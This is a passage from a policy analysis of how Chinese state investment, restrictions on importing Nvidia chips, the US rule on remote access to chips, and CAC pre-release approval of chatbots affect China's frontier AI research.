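| Moonshot | July 2026 | National AI Industry Investment Fund | $3.5 billion |
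| DeepSeek | October 2026 | Several state-backed institutions | Nearly $16 billion |

Zhipu planned to use the Hangzhou funding round to improve its general-purpose GLM model and to serve businesses in the surrounding province and the Yangtze delta, according to a Reuters report carried in HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*. Because the city's investment covered both, it would be hard to say how much of the money went to frontier research.

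DeepSeek had long refused outside capital and relied on the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It changed course in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. Investors in its first round had to pay into a partnership run by Liang, could not vote and could not sell for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly, kept its votes and was free to sell. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* attributes these terms to The Information, and Reuters could not immediately verify them.

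The fund holds only about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to business registrations reported in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The investment column gives the cost of the stake as about 980 million yuan. The author may have calculated this by taking 0.28% of the roughly 350 billion yuan valuation implied by another investor's filing, which gives the same amount. If the figure is right, the fund supplied about 2% of the round. Liang had reportedly committed 20 billion yuan of his own money.

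With a 0.28% stake, the state fund cannot outvote other shareholders, though DeepSeek's founder, Liang, may listen to it for other reasons. The fund almost certainly knew that DeepSeek was not an applications company. In the weeks before the round closed, Liang repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

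Moonshot's funding round came after it had presented a frontier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 was then the largest open-weight model yet released. News of the investment followed on 29 July, with the national AI fund among the lead investors, according to Exame's *Moonshot AI atinge avaliação de US$ 35 bilhões após nova rodada* (2026). DeepSeek had also become famous more than a year before the fund invested in it. Because the fund invested in companies that had already succeeded, its stakes are better evidence that the state approves of frontier research than that the state made it possible.

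RAND likewise attributes most of the growth in China's AI industry to private technology companies. It estimates private investment by companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance at tens of billions of dollars, not counting state support. Withholding public money would therefore not be enough to hold back frontier research.

### State laboratories and other routes to AGI

Local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen have also set up their own AI laboratories. RAND lists one public institute, the Beijing Academy of AI, which makes the WuDao models, alongside DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot as developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt). It classes Shanghai AI Lab and Zhejiang Lab as public research organisations, and counts the national science foundation and provincial research budgets among the sources of support for AI research.

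State support extends well beyond language models. Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at MIIT, said at a State Council (国务院) Information Office briefing in August 2026 that the ministry would support high-end training chips and algorithms that handle pictures and sound as well as text. It would also work on brain-inspired intelligence, which borrows from the structure of the brain, and on world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. Wei gave a similar list at an industry conference, reported in TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, and said the AI fund would help attract private investment.

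The 15th Five-Year Plan connects this variety to AGI. In the chapter on compute, algorithms and data, the planners encourage work on agents, embodied systems and groups of cooperating AI systems, and call for exploring "development paths" for 通用人工智能, the disputed term for AGI. The term appears in a list of different technical approaches, so it is hard to read as just another name for chatbots. The planners also want a study of whether to build ultra-large computing clusters.

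The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued further guidelines on 21 October 2026. They list AI, embodied intelligence, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces as fields in which China should pursue several technical routes, according to National Law Review's *China Issues “Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation”* (2026).

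Money for these routes could be seen as a diversion from frontier research or as another way of pursuing it. A laboratory that models the brain may aim at AGI without training anything close to the most capable existing models, so its budget doesn't pay for frontier research in the usual sense. Good researchers are also scarce, and those working on brain-inspired chips aren't improving language models. If large language models turn out to be the way to AGI, China will have used that money and talent badly.

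But the scientists who favour these routes doubt that language models will be enough. World models and robot controllers are also often large neural networks trained on many chips, so progress on them can help general-purpose models. Private investors already fund language models heavily, so a public grant probably adds more in a field they neglect.

Some of the spending on robots is ordinary industrial policy. Several of the robot makers backed by state funds already sell machines, and officials would want a robot industry regardless of AGI. The spending seems to reflect an emphasis on robots rather than a diversion of money from language models, since the national AI fund bought stakes in companies working on each during the same two years.

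### What officials may no longer do

The government began warning about crowding before AI Plus. In March 2024 Xi said that developing "new quality productive forces", his term for growth driven by science and advanced industry, must not lead to rushes and bubbles. In July 2025 he cautioned against excessive local government investment in AI, according to Fortune.

At a briefing on 29 August 2025, a few days after the State Council published AI Plus, NDRC official Zhang Kailin promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" in AI. He said each province should build on its own strengths and not duplicate what others were doing. He did not say which part of the industry had gone too far. Fortune suggested data centres, citing a Bloomberg analysis which found that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in the western deserts.

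Policymakers were thinking of the electric-car industry, where too many factories had helped push down prices across the economy. This economic concern prompted the warning, and any slowing of frontier research would be a side effect. At the same briefing, the NDRC promised more support for private companies that might become "dark horses", which Fortune took to mean start-ups like DeepSeek.

On 9 October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on new quality productive forces, with 19 tasks for the 15th Five-Year Plan period. The guidelines told officials to avoid bubbles, blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors, according to the Reuters report *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) in The Business Times. Anyone responsible for major losses from blind investment would be held accountable.

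The Party and the State Council (国务院) addressed the passage on liability to leading officials at all levels. It would cover a mayor whose city borrowed for a data centre that stands empty, and in practice probably also the managers of local state funds, who answer to such officials. It doesn't cover Tencent buying shares in DeepSeek with its own money. Documents of this type, called "Opinions", give policy direction without the direct force of law, but officials whose careers depend on their superiors will probably take the threat of liability seriously.

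"Blind investment" is a flexible term, and officials will learn what it means mostly by seeing whom their superiors punish. The obvious targets are projects that many places start at once because the central government has praised the technology, such as data centres without customers or provincial chatbots that duplicate existing ones. The 15th Five-Year Plan also calls for orderly construction of computing facilities, and for regions to be moderate in building those meant for uses that need quick responses.

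One passage of the guidelines does apply to research itself. It calls for large scientific facilities and innovation platforms to be open to shared use and for avoiding "duplication and fragmentation", as translated in National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026). A province planning to copy a neighbour's AI research platform might have to drop the plan. Some researchers could lose their projects as a result, although a copied platform is unlikely to produce frontier advances.

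### Support for research in the same guidelines

In the guidelines, the Party and the State Council (国务院) also call for breakthroughs in basic AI theory and core AI technologies, and for a stronger supply of computing power, algorithms and data. Officials may turn companies' own research into national projects if it serves strategic needs, and capable private companies may lead major national research tasks. The Party and the State Council also want government funds to attract long-term investors to young technology companies. A frontier laboratory could benefit from all of these measures.

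The part on how officials judge research comes closest to diversion. Officials are to plan a science project's commercial use when they approve it, and to assess how well the results work in practice when it ends. An NDRC official explained this by citing Xi's remark that innovation is not complete when researchers publish papers or obtain patents, because the results must also reach industry.

These assessments, together with the threat of liability, could change what a cautious official funds. For example, a city might have to choose between funding a start-up's next training run and a set of hospital chatbots. The training run may produce a much better model or nothing, while the chatbots will almost certainly give the official something to show an inspector. An official who fears both a failed assessment and an inquiry into losses will choose the chatbots. If the city had already promised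 the money to the start-up, that choice diverts it from model training.

The document offers some protection against that kind of caution. It supports basic research driven by free exploration, and it only asks officials to "explore" the new way of evaluating projects. It also promises a system for sharing the risks of investment in "future industries". The list of those industries includes embodied intelligence, quantum technology and nuclear fusion, but not language models. Officials who want to take a large risk on AI may therefore find it easier to back robots than language models.

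These incentives are not orders to stop anything. Zhang announced no cancellation in August 2025, and the AI passage in the October 2026 guidelines sets no limit on the size of a model or training run. Some investment certainly continued. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in the same month as the guidelines, and its backers included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Reuters had reported in July that DeepSeek was planning another round, so the investors may have decided before the guidelines appeared. But they decided more than a year after the NDRC's warning, so it evidently had not deterred them.

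### Would fewer projects help the leading laboratories?

Restricting local projects could speed up frontier research. If fifty cities each buy a few hundred chips for a local model that nobody uses, stopping them leaves more chips, engineers and money for the few companies that can build a frontier model. RAND gives this argument some support, since its main example of waste in China's AI policy is the inefficient allocation of chips to companies. In the October guidelines, the Party and the State Council also call for concentrating resources and companies in specialised clusters.

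The savings would have to reach the laboratories, though, and money often won't. A county that gives up a data centre may build a road instead or borrow less. The leading laboratories were also not short of investors in 2026. Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. The argument is stronger for chips, which are harder to get, but a laboratory gains only if it can buy or rent the spare chips in groups large enough for training.

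To concentrate support, officials also have to know which companies will lead. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek's growth, and officials choosing national champions in 2023 would probably have passed it over. The government seems aware of this problem. In the summer of 2026, MIIT and six other ministries opened a competition for 24 innovation tasks in AI, humanoid robots, computing power and other fields. They planned to judge applicants on technical ability and commercial promise ahead of size or number of patents, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (2026).

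Rivalry between cities, which the NDRC wants to restrain, has sometimes led them to fund frontier research. Zhipu received money from state-backed investors in Beijing and Hangzhou within about three months, and Hangzhou invested partly to become an AI centre. Both cities could still justify such investments as building on local strengths, but a promising laboratory in a province with no AI industry would find it harder to win local backing. Consolidation may therefore help leading laboratories a little and hurt newcomers, and its net effect on frontier research could be close to zero.

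The available evidence on public money fits a policy of promoting applications much better than one of restraining frontier research. State funds support applications heavily, but they have also bought stakes in companies that openly pursue AGI, and the limits on investment are aimed at wasteful local officials. It is plausible that a small amount of money is being diverted from frontier research, especially if officials respond to the October 2026 guidelines by avoiding any project that might fail.

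## Access to advanced chips

The Chinese government's restrictions on buying Nvidia chips are more likely to have slowed frontier research than anything else it has done to the AI industry since 2025. In January 2026, officials told companies not to buy the H200, the best Nvidia chip the US government allowed China to buy, unless it was necessary. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Officials apparently wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, and they made exceptions for training models. American export controls have also limited China's supply of Nvidia chips since 2022.

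### Why a shortage affects training first

A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about 3 terabytes of memory if each parameter needs one byte. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take more than 20 of them. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange their latest adjustments to it. A slow connection or a single failed chip can hold up all the other chips.

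Inference, or answering users' questions, is easier to divide among chips than the initial training of a model. Each question can go to a different group of chips, even in a different city, and a failure in one group affects only the users it serves. Many applications also run on small models that fit on one server. Serving hundreds of millions of people still takes an enormous number of chips, but they can be older, less powerful and spread across several sites. Post-training falls in between, because much of it consists of generating separate attempts at a task.

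Chinese chips are much closer to being good enough for inference than for training. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says Chinese alternatives have yet to match the capabilities of Nvidia's H200, which make it useful for training, especially with Nvidia's own software. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts Nvidia's newer Rubin chip at 35 to 50 petaflops, depending on the task (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Huawei's Ascend 950DT reaches 2 petaflops at best. Huawei can partly make up for this by linking more chips together, but that uses more electricity and means more parts can fail during a long training run.

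### What Washington allowed before November 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration banned and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export controls. In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's performance.

The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, began to review H200 applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists several conditions that BIS attached. For example, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received for domestic use, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips.

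Washington then cleared nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data from a House of Representatives committee cited in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). American permission was no longer the main obstacle to exporting the H200 to China.

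### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also rent chips better than the H200 in other countries. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also publishes on AI, renting is the biggest way China gets American computing power, and most of the machines are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. They carried the training data in suitcases, each packed with 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

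On 19 November 2026 BIS brought in a rule to restrict this. BIS (2026) gave the purpose as making sure that companies cannot get round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The main terms, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), are these:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China or certain other countries.
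- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. This is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- Operators that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned customers.

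The threshold is low for a training run. If the servers in Malaysia each held eight chips, as is common, the four engineers used about 2,400 chips. That is more than three times the threshold if the chips were similar to H100s. A company that only wants to answer users' questions could stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. A laboratory pre-training a large model would have to connect the sites, which would then count as one.

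BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by retailers and social media, but not systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The American rule exempts one of the most profitable practical applications of AI but covers the models that frontier laboratories build, a distinction that no Chinese measure on chips makes.

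The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that starts renting them to Chinese companies after the rule took effect needs authorisation for the change of use, as explained in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In guidance of 1 December, BIS gave 17 February 2027 as the deadline for existing services and said it would decide applications case by case, according to the American broadcaster VOA. If BIS grants many licences, the rule's effect could be modest.

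### GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

One week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that two Chinese laboratories faced delays (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One source said the rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

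Tom's Hardware, summarising the same report, said that Zhipu had postponed its releases because of reduced access to chips. But Reuters' source said GLM-5.5 had been held up so far partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rule is a reason to expect further delay, but it can hardly explain why a model due in November was already late when the rule came in on the 19th.

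Moonshot is more exposed, because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months, most recently Kimi K3 in July 2026. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot lost all access to overseas computing power, and that data centres in China could not make up the shortfall. The person estimated that Kimi K4 might come around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. But the rule applies there too, so moving would help only if the European operator got a licence or stayed below the threshold.

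None of the sources blamed an official in Beijing for either delay.

### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of how much computing power China has relative to the United States depend heavily on what they include. 80,000 Hours says that the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China and makes about 50 times as much, but it doesn't define either figure. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated what share of China's computing power is rented abroad, according to a Nikkei Asia article cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

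| Estimate | What it appears to count | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The US has about 16 times China's AI computing power (80,000 Hours) | All the AI chips each country has | Whether chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count as China's |
| The US makes about 50 times as much (80,000 Hours) | New chips, probably per year | How it treats chips that American companies design and have made in Taiwan |
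| American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (80,000 Hours) | Chips that China buys, rents or smuggles | Whether the forecast takes the November rule into account |
| Remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh) | Chips that Chinese companies use in other countries | The same |

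The second ratio must include chips that American companies design but don't make, since TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's H200. This ratio is larger than the first because China has been able to buy, rent and smuggle far more computing power than it can make. If the 16 to 1 ratio counts rented chips as China's and they are a quarter of its total, the November rule could raise the ratio to about 21 to 1 by cutting off all of them.

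Neither ratio shows how much computing power went into the best Chinese model, because that also depends on how much of the country's total goes to a single training run rather than to serving customers. A national average also hides differences between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas centres than other Chinese developers, which use a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

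### How Beijing restricted purchases

The Chinese restrictions began in the summer of 2025, soon after Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. In August officials warned Chinese companies to avoid the chip because of concerns about its security and quality, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Sales effectively stopped, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. In November Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

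Trump's decision on the H200 gave officials a harder choice, because companies wanted this chip far more. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) summarises press reports from the first half of January 2026. On 7 January it relayed a report by The Information that the government had ordered companies to pause purchases while it considered conditions, such as requiring them to buy a certain share of Chinese chips too. A day later Bloomberg expected approval within the quarter for commercial use, but not for the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure or state-owned enterprises.

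On 13 January, officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week they also told customs agents that the chips could not enter the country. Reuters attributed this to people briefed on the matter, one of whom called it "basically a ban for now" (*China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*, Asia Financial). The officials did not give reasons or say how long the restrictions would last. By that time, Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, at about $27,000 each.

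Officials relaxed the ban six months later. The Information reported in July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be fewer than 200,000. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

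ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware).

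Reuters gave the figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong in early November, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. MIIT, the NDRC, Nvidia, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not respond to questions. The US government treats Hong Kong as part of China for export control, so chips that had lawfully reached Hong Kong had already passed the American controls and needed only Chinese permission.

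The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence, though. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, and Kessler had said in mid-July that hardly any had arrived. Yet Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would buy about 90,000 H200s at the same price, and some of the revenue came from related products. Nvidia may not record a sale until the customer takes delivery, or the sources' number may be too high. Even 90,000 chips would be several times what any one company is known to have received.

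On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

Semafor reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and that government officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's technology. This is the closest known link between official pressure and a late frontier model. The report doesn't name the officials, and "encouraged" could mean anything from a friendly suggestion to an instruction that a well-known company could not safely ignore.

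If the report is right, an official act contributed to the delay, because DeepSeek spent time on hardware that could not do the job when it might have trained on Nvidia chips from the start. How much time it lost is unclear. DeepSeek also had its own reasons to try the other hardware, since Washington could cut off Nvidia's chips at any moment.

DeepSeek has kept working with Huawei and, according to Tom's Hardware, has been adapting its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Triolo said that Zhipu and DeepSeek were helping to build systems around Huawei's processors, and he called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Chan told VOA that developers who had already adapted to Chinese hardware would have a head start under the new American rule. Adapting to Huawei's hardware delayed DeepSeek in 2025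 but may therefore save it time in 2027.

Huawei has supply problems too. Export controls keep China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines and the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips had Chinese-made memory. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Huawei therefore probably can't meet all the demand from laboratories that officials tell to buy its chips.

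### From purchase guidance to a late model

The import restrictions slowed frontier research only if officials discouraged purchases, companies ended up with fewer usable chips, and at least one laboratory delayed or shrank a training run as a result.

The guidance is well documented for an unpublished measure. Reuters, The Information and Bloomberg each had their own sources, and later events fit their accounts. The exact terms are uncertain, partly because officials seem to have left them vague so they could change them later.

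Prices are also good evidence that companies got fewer H200s than they wanted. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold on the mainland for more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, according to CNA. That was three times the price a year earlier. It is over $110,000 per chip, four times the price in the January orders, though the server price also covers other parts. Buyers would not have paid so much on the mainland if the chips in Hong Kong could have crossed the border freely.

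Companies lost less computing power than the loss of H200s suggests, because they found substitutes. Besides renting chips abroad, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with the export controls. Their combined list price was more than $35 billion. These cards are probably better suited to inference than to large training runs, but companies that use them to serve customers can keep their better chips for training.

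Some laboratories may also have obtained chips illegally. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars Nvidia from selling to China. Even if he is right, this would not prove smuggling, because renting Blackwell chips abroad was legal before the November rule. But it would mean the four laboratories trained on better chips than the H200 while Beijing was keeping the H200 out of China.

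CNA's sources describe a chip shortage but do not connect it to any particular model or training run. The known delays have other causes. DeepSeek's followed a failure with Huawei chips, and Zhipu's followed better defences against distillation. The import restrictions may still have delayed a model without the company saying so, since companies have little reason to blame their own government in public. A shortage can also harm research without delaying a model. Researchers usually test ideas on smaller runs before a large one, and a laboratory with too few chips may test fewer ideas.

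### Official measures that add computing power

Chinese governments also spend money to make computing power cheaper and easier to find. The national computing network is meant to let users in crowded eastern cities draw on data centres in the west, where land and electricity cost less. Several cities give companies vouchers towards the cost of renting computing power. Chongqing plans to increase the computing power it can allocate fivefold by 2030, one of the more ambitious local targets.

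Such targets can look more impressive than they are. Chongqing plans to add 120,000 petaflops, which would require 120,000 Ascend 950DT chips if the city counts calculations at 8-bit precision. At 4-bit precision it would need only 60,000, because each chip can perform twice as many of the simpler calculations. The target also doesn't show whether the chips will be in one cluster that can train a large model or in dozens of small centres that can't. This is part of the reason the NDRC has warned about duplicate projects. Vouchers help start-ups pay for experiments, but they don't relieve the shortage of chips.

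The exceptions to the import restrictions probably matter more to leading developers. In January officials were already discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development. In July they told companies they could buy H200s for training but should give Chinese processors priority for inference. Ten thousand H200s is about four times the number of chips the engineers rented in Malaysia, so a company that received them could train a serious model.

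It is unclear whether smaller laboratories benefited. The Information named Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July, and the August deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent. Moonshot was still relying on overseas data centres in November. Case-by-case approval tends to favour companies with good connections in Beijing and staff to handle the paperwork.

### Restraint, diversion or side effect

The reported motives are security concerns, protecting Chinese chipmakers and reducing dependence on American technology. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group suggested that Beijing was also bargaining for an end to other American controls. A wish to hold back frontier models is the least plausible motive, because officials reserved the scarcest chips for training them.

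That allocation is also evidence against diversion, because the July terms steered the best chips to training and the weaker ones to everyday use. For a while, however, the January restrictions may have unintentionally made serving users easier relative to training, because they pushed companies towards Chinese chips, which are better at inference.

The evidence best supports the view that any setback to AI developers was a side effect of helping China's chip industry, although officials almost certainly foresaw it. The Decoder concluded in January that the government had put the chip industry ahead of developers' easy access to chips, so officials knowingly accepted the consequences for developers. Some of them probably expected developers to make up any lost ground later, because laboratories with a reliable Chinese supplier would no longer depend on decisions in Washington. Chan expects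 the American rule to have a similar effect, widening the gap in the near term but reducing China's vulnerability over time.

The side effect has probably been modest so far, because Chinese laboratories could rent abroad the chips they could not import. The November rule makes renting abroad much harder. A laboratory that loses its machines in Malaysia will need chips at home, and the largest known supply is the stockpile in Hong Kong, which only Chinese officials can release. If they keep it there while Moonshot's next model slips to mid-2027, Beijing and Washington will share responsibility for the delay.

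## Approval of AI services before public release

Since August 2023, companies in China have needed the CAC's approval before releasing a chatbot built on their own model to the public. In the first year, this requirement delayed launches by months and led some companies to give up on generative AI. But laboratories may train models of any size without the CAC's approval. The rules therefore restrict consumer products, which are one kind of practical application, and affect frontier research mainly through training data and lost sales.

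### Which services need approval

Seven Chinese central government agencies, including the CAC and the NDRC, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Under Article 2, the measures apply to anyone in China who uses generative AI to "provide services for generating text, images, audio, video, and other content to the public" (translation by the law firm Han Kun, 2023). The same article exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public.

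The agencies' draft of April 2023 had a wider scope. According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), it covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, directly or indirectly. In the final text, the agencies removed "develops" and limited the rules to those who serve the public directly. The exemption suits the main purpose of the rules, which is to keep forbidden content away from Chinese readers, because even a highly capable model has no public readers if only its developers can use it.

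The boundary is still vague in places. Covington's *A Practitioner’s Guide to China’s New Generative AI Reg* (2023) notes that the Measures do not define "to the public", and that a model's developer and a company selling a product built on it could both count as providers. A laboratory that sells access through a programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send questions to the model, is also a provider under the technical standards. It is less clear whether publishing an open-weight model makes the developer a provider, since the developer may not run any service.

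### How a new chatbot gets approved

A start-up that wants to launch a chatbot using a model it trained itself has to register its algorithm and file the model. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* calls the registration largely a formality, but for the filing, the authorities test the model directly in several rounds. A start-up that builds its chatbot on another company's filed model through an API only has to register with the CAC's local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

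Before filing, the start-up assesses its own training data and the model's answers, or pays another company to do so. The method comes from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by a national committee on cybersecurity standards. A fuller national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main tests:

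| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions likely to produce forbidden content | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

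An acceptable answer avoids 31 listed risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and disclosing trade secrets. The company needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks that concern politics, violence, false information or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others. The last test in the table covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail.

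None of these tests measures how capable the model is. In 2024 TC260 also asked providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it set no test for either. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* describes a draft of the later standard as mainly a way to stop AI from generating content the Party finds objectionable. According to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, providers have lighter duties on other risks before release.

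Under the 2024 procedure, the start-up's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the assessment. They may report that the model does not meet a requirement, as long as they explain the reason and how they plan to fix it. The start-up then files through its local cyberspace office, as Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) describes. The national CAC must also review any model that the company developed itself.

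ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* puts the wait for approval at two to five months. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, puts it at three to six months. The developer has to finish the model before submitting it.

If a model does badly in one round of official testing, the company can train it further on the questions it got wrong and try again. Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate, because the CAC's totals include only services that completed the process. After launch, the authorities can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct faults or seriously breaks the rules, according to PwC. The standard requires the company to do a new in-house assessment after any important update to the model.

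### How the rules reach training data

The requirements for training data affect research more than the tests of answers do, because they apply before pre-training starts. A laboratory must not use any part of a source, such as a website, if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy" information. The laboratory must also combine foreign and Chinese sources in "reasonable" proportions, but the State Administration for Market Regulation does not define "reasonable".

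Some requirements look impossible to meet in full. A company must get consent from every person whose personal information appears in the training data, unless another law provides otherwise, and must not infringe anyone's copyright. But developers train large models on enormous amounts of internet text, which names millions of people and includes many copyrighted works. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

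DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax are also listed among the organisations that drafted the standard, and none of them would have wanted to ban its own training methods. Laboratories will most likely filter out political material carefully and do what they can about the rest. They will lose some useful text and some engineers' time, but no source links this to a weaker or later frontier model.

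### The slow start of 2023 and 2024

The best evidence that the rules held Chinese developers back comes from 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Chinese authorities did not approve the first domestic services for public use until August 2023. In *China keeps generative AI on simmer*, published in 2024 by the German think tank MERICS, Wendy Chang argued that the delay had directly made China's developers less vibrant. She concluded that Beijing wanted "measured progress rather than cutting-edge innovation" and might accept falling behind in generative AI to keep control.

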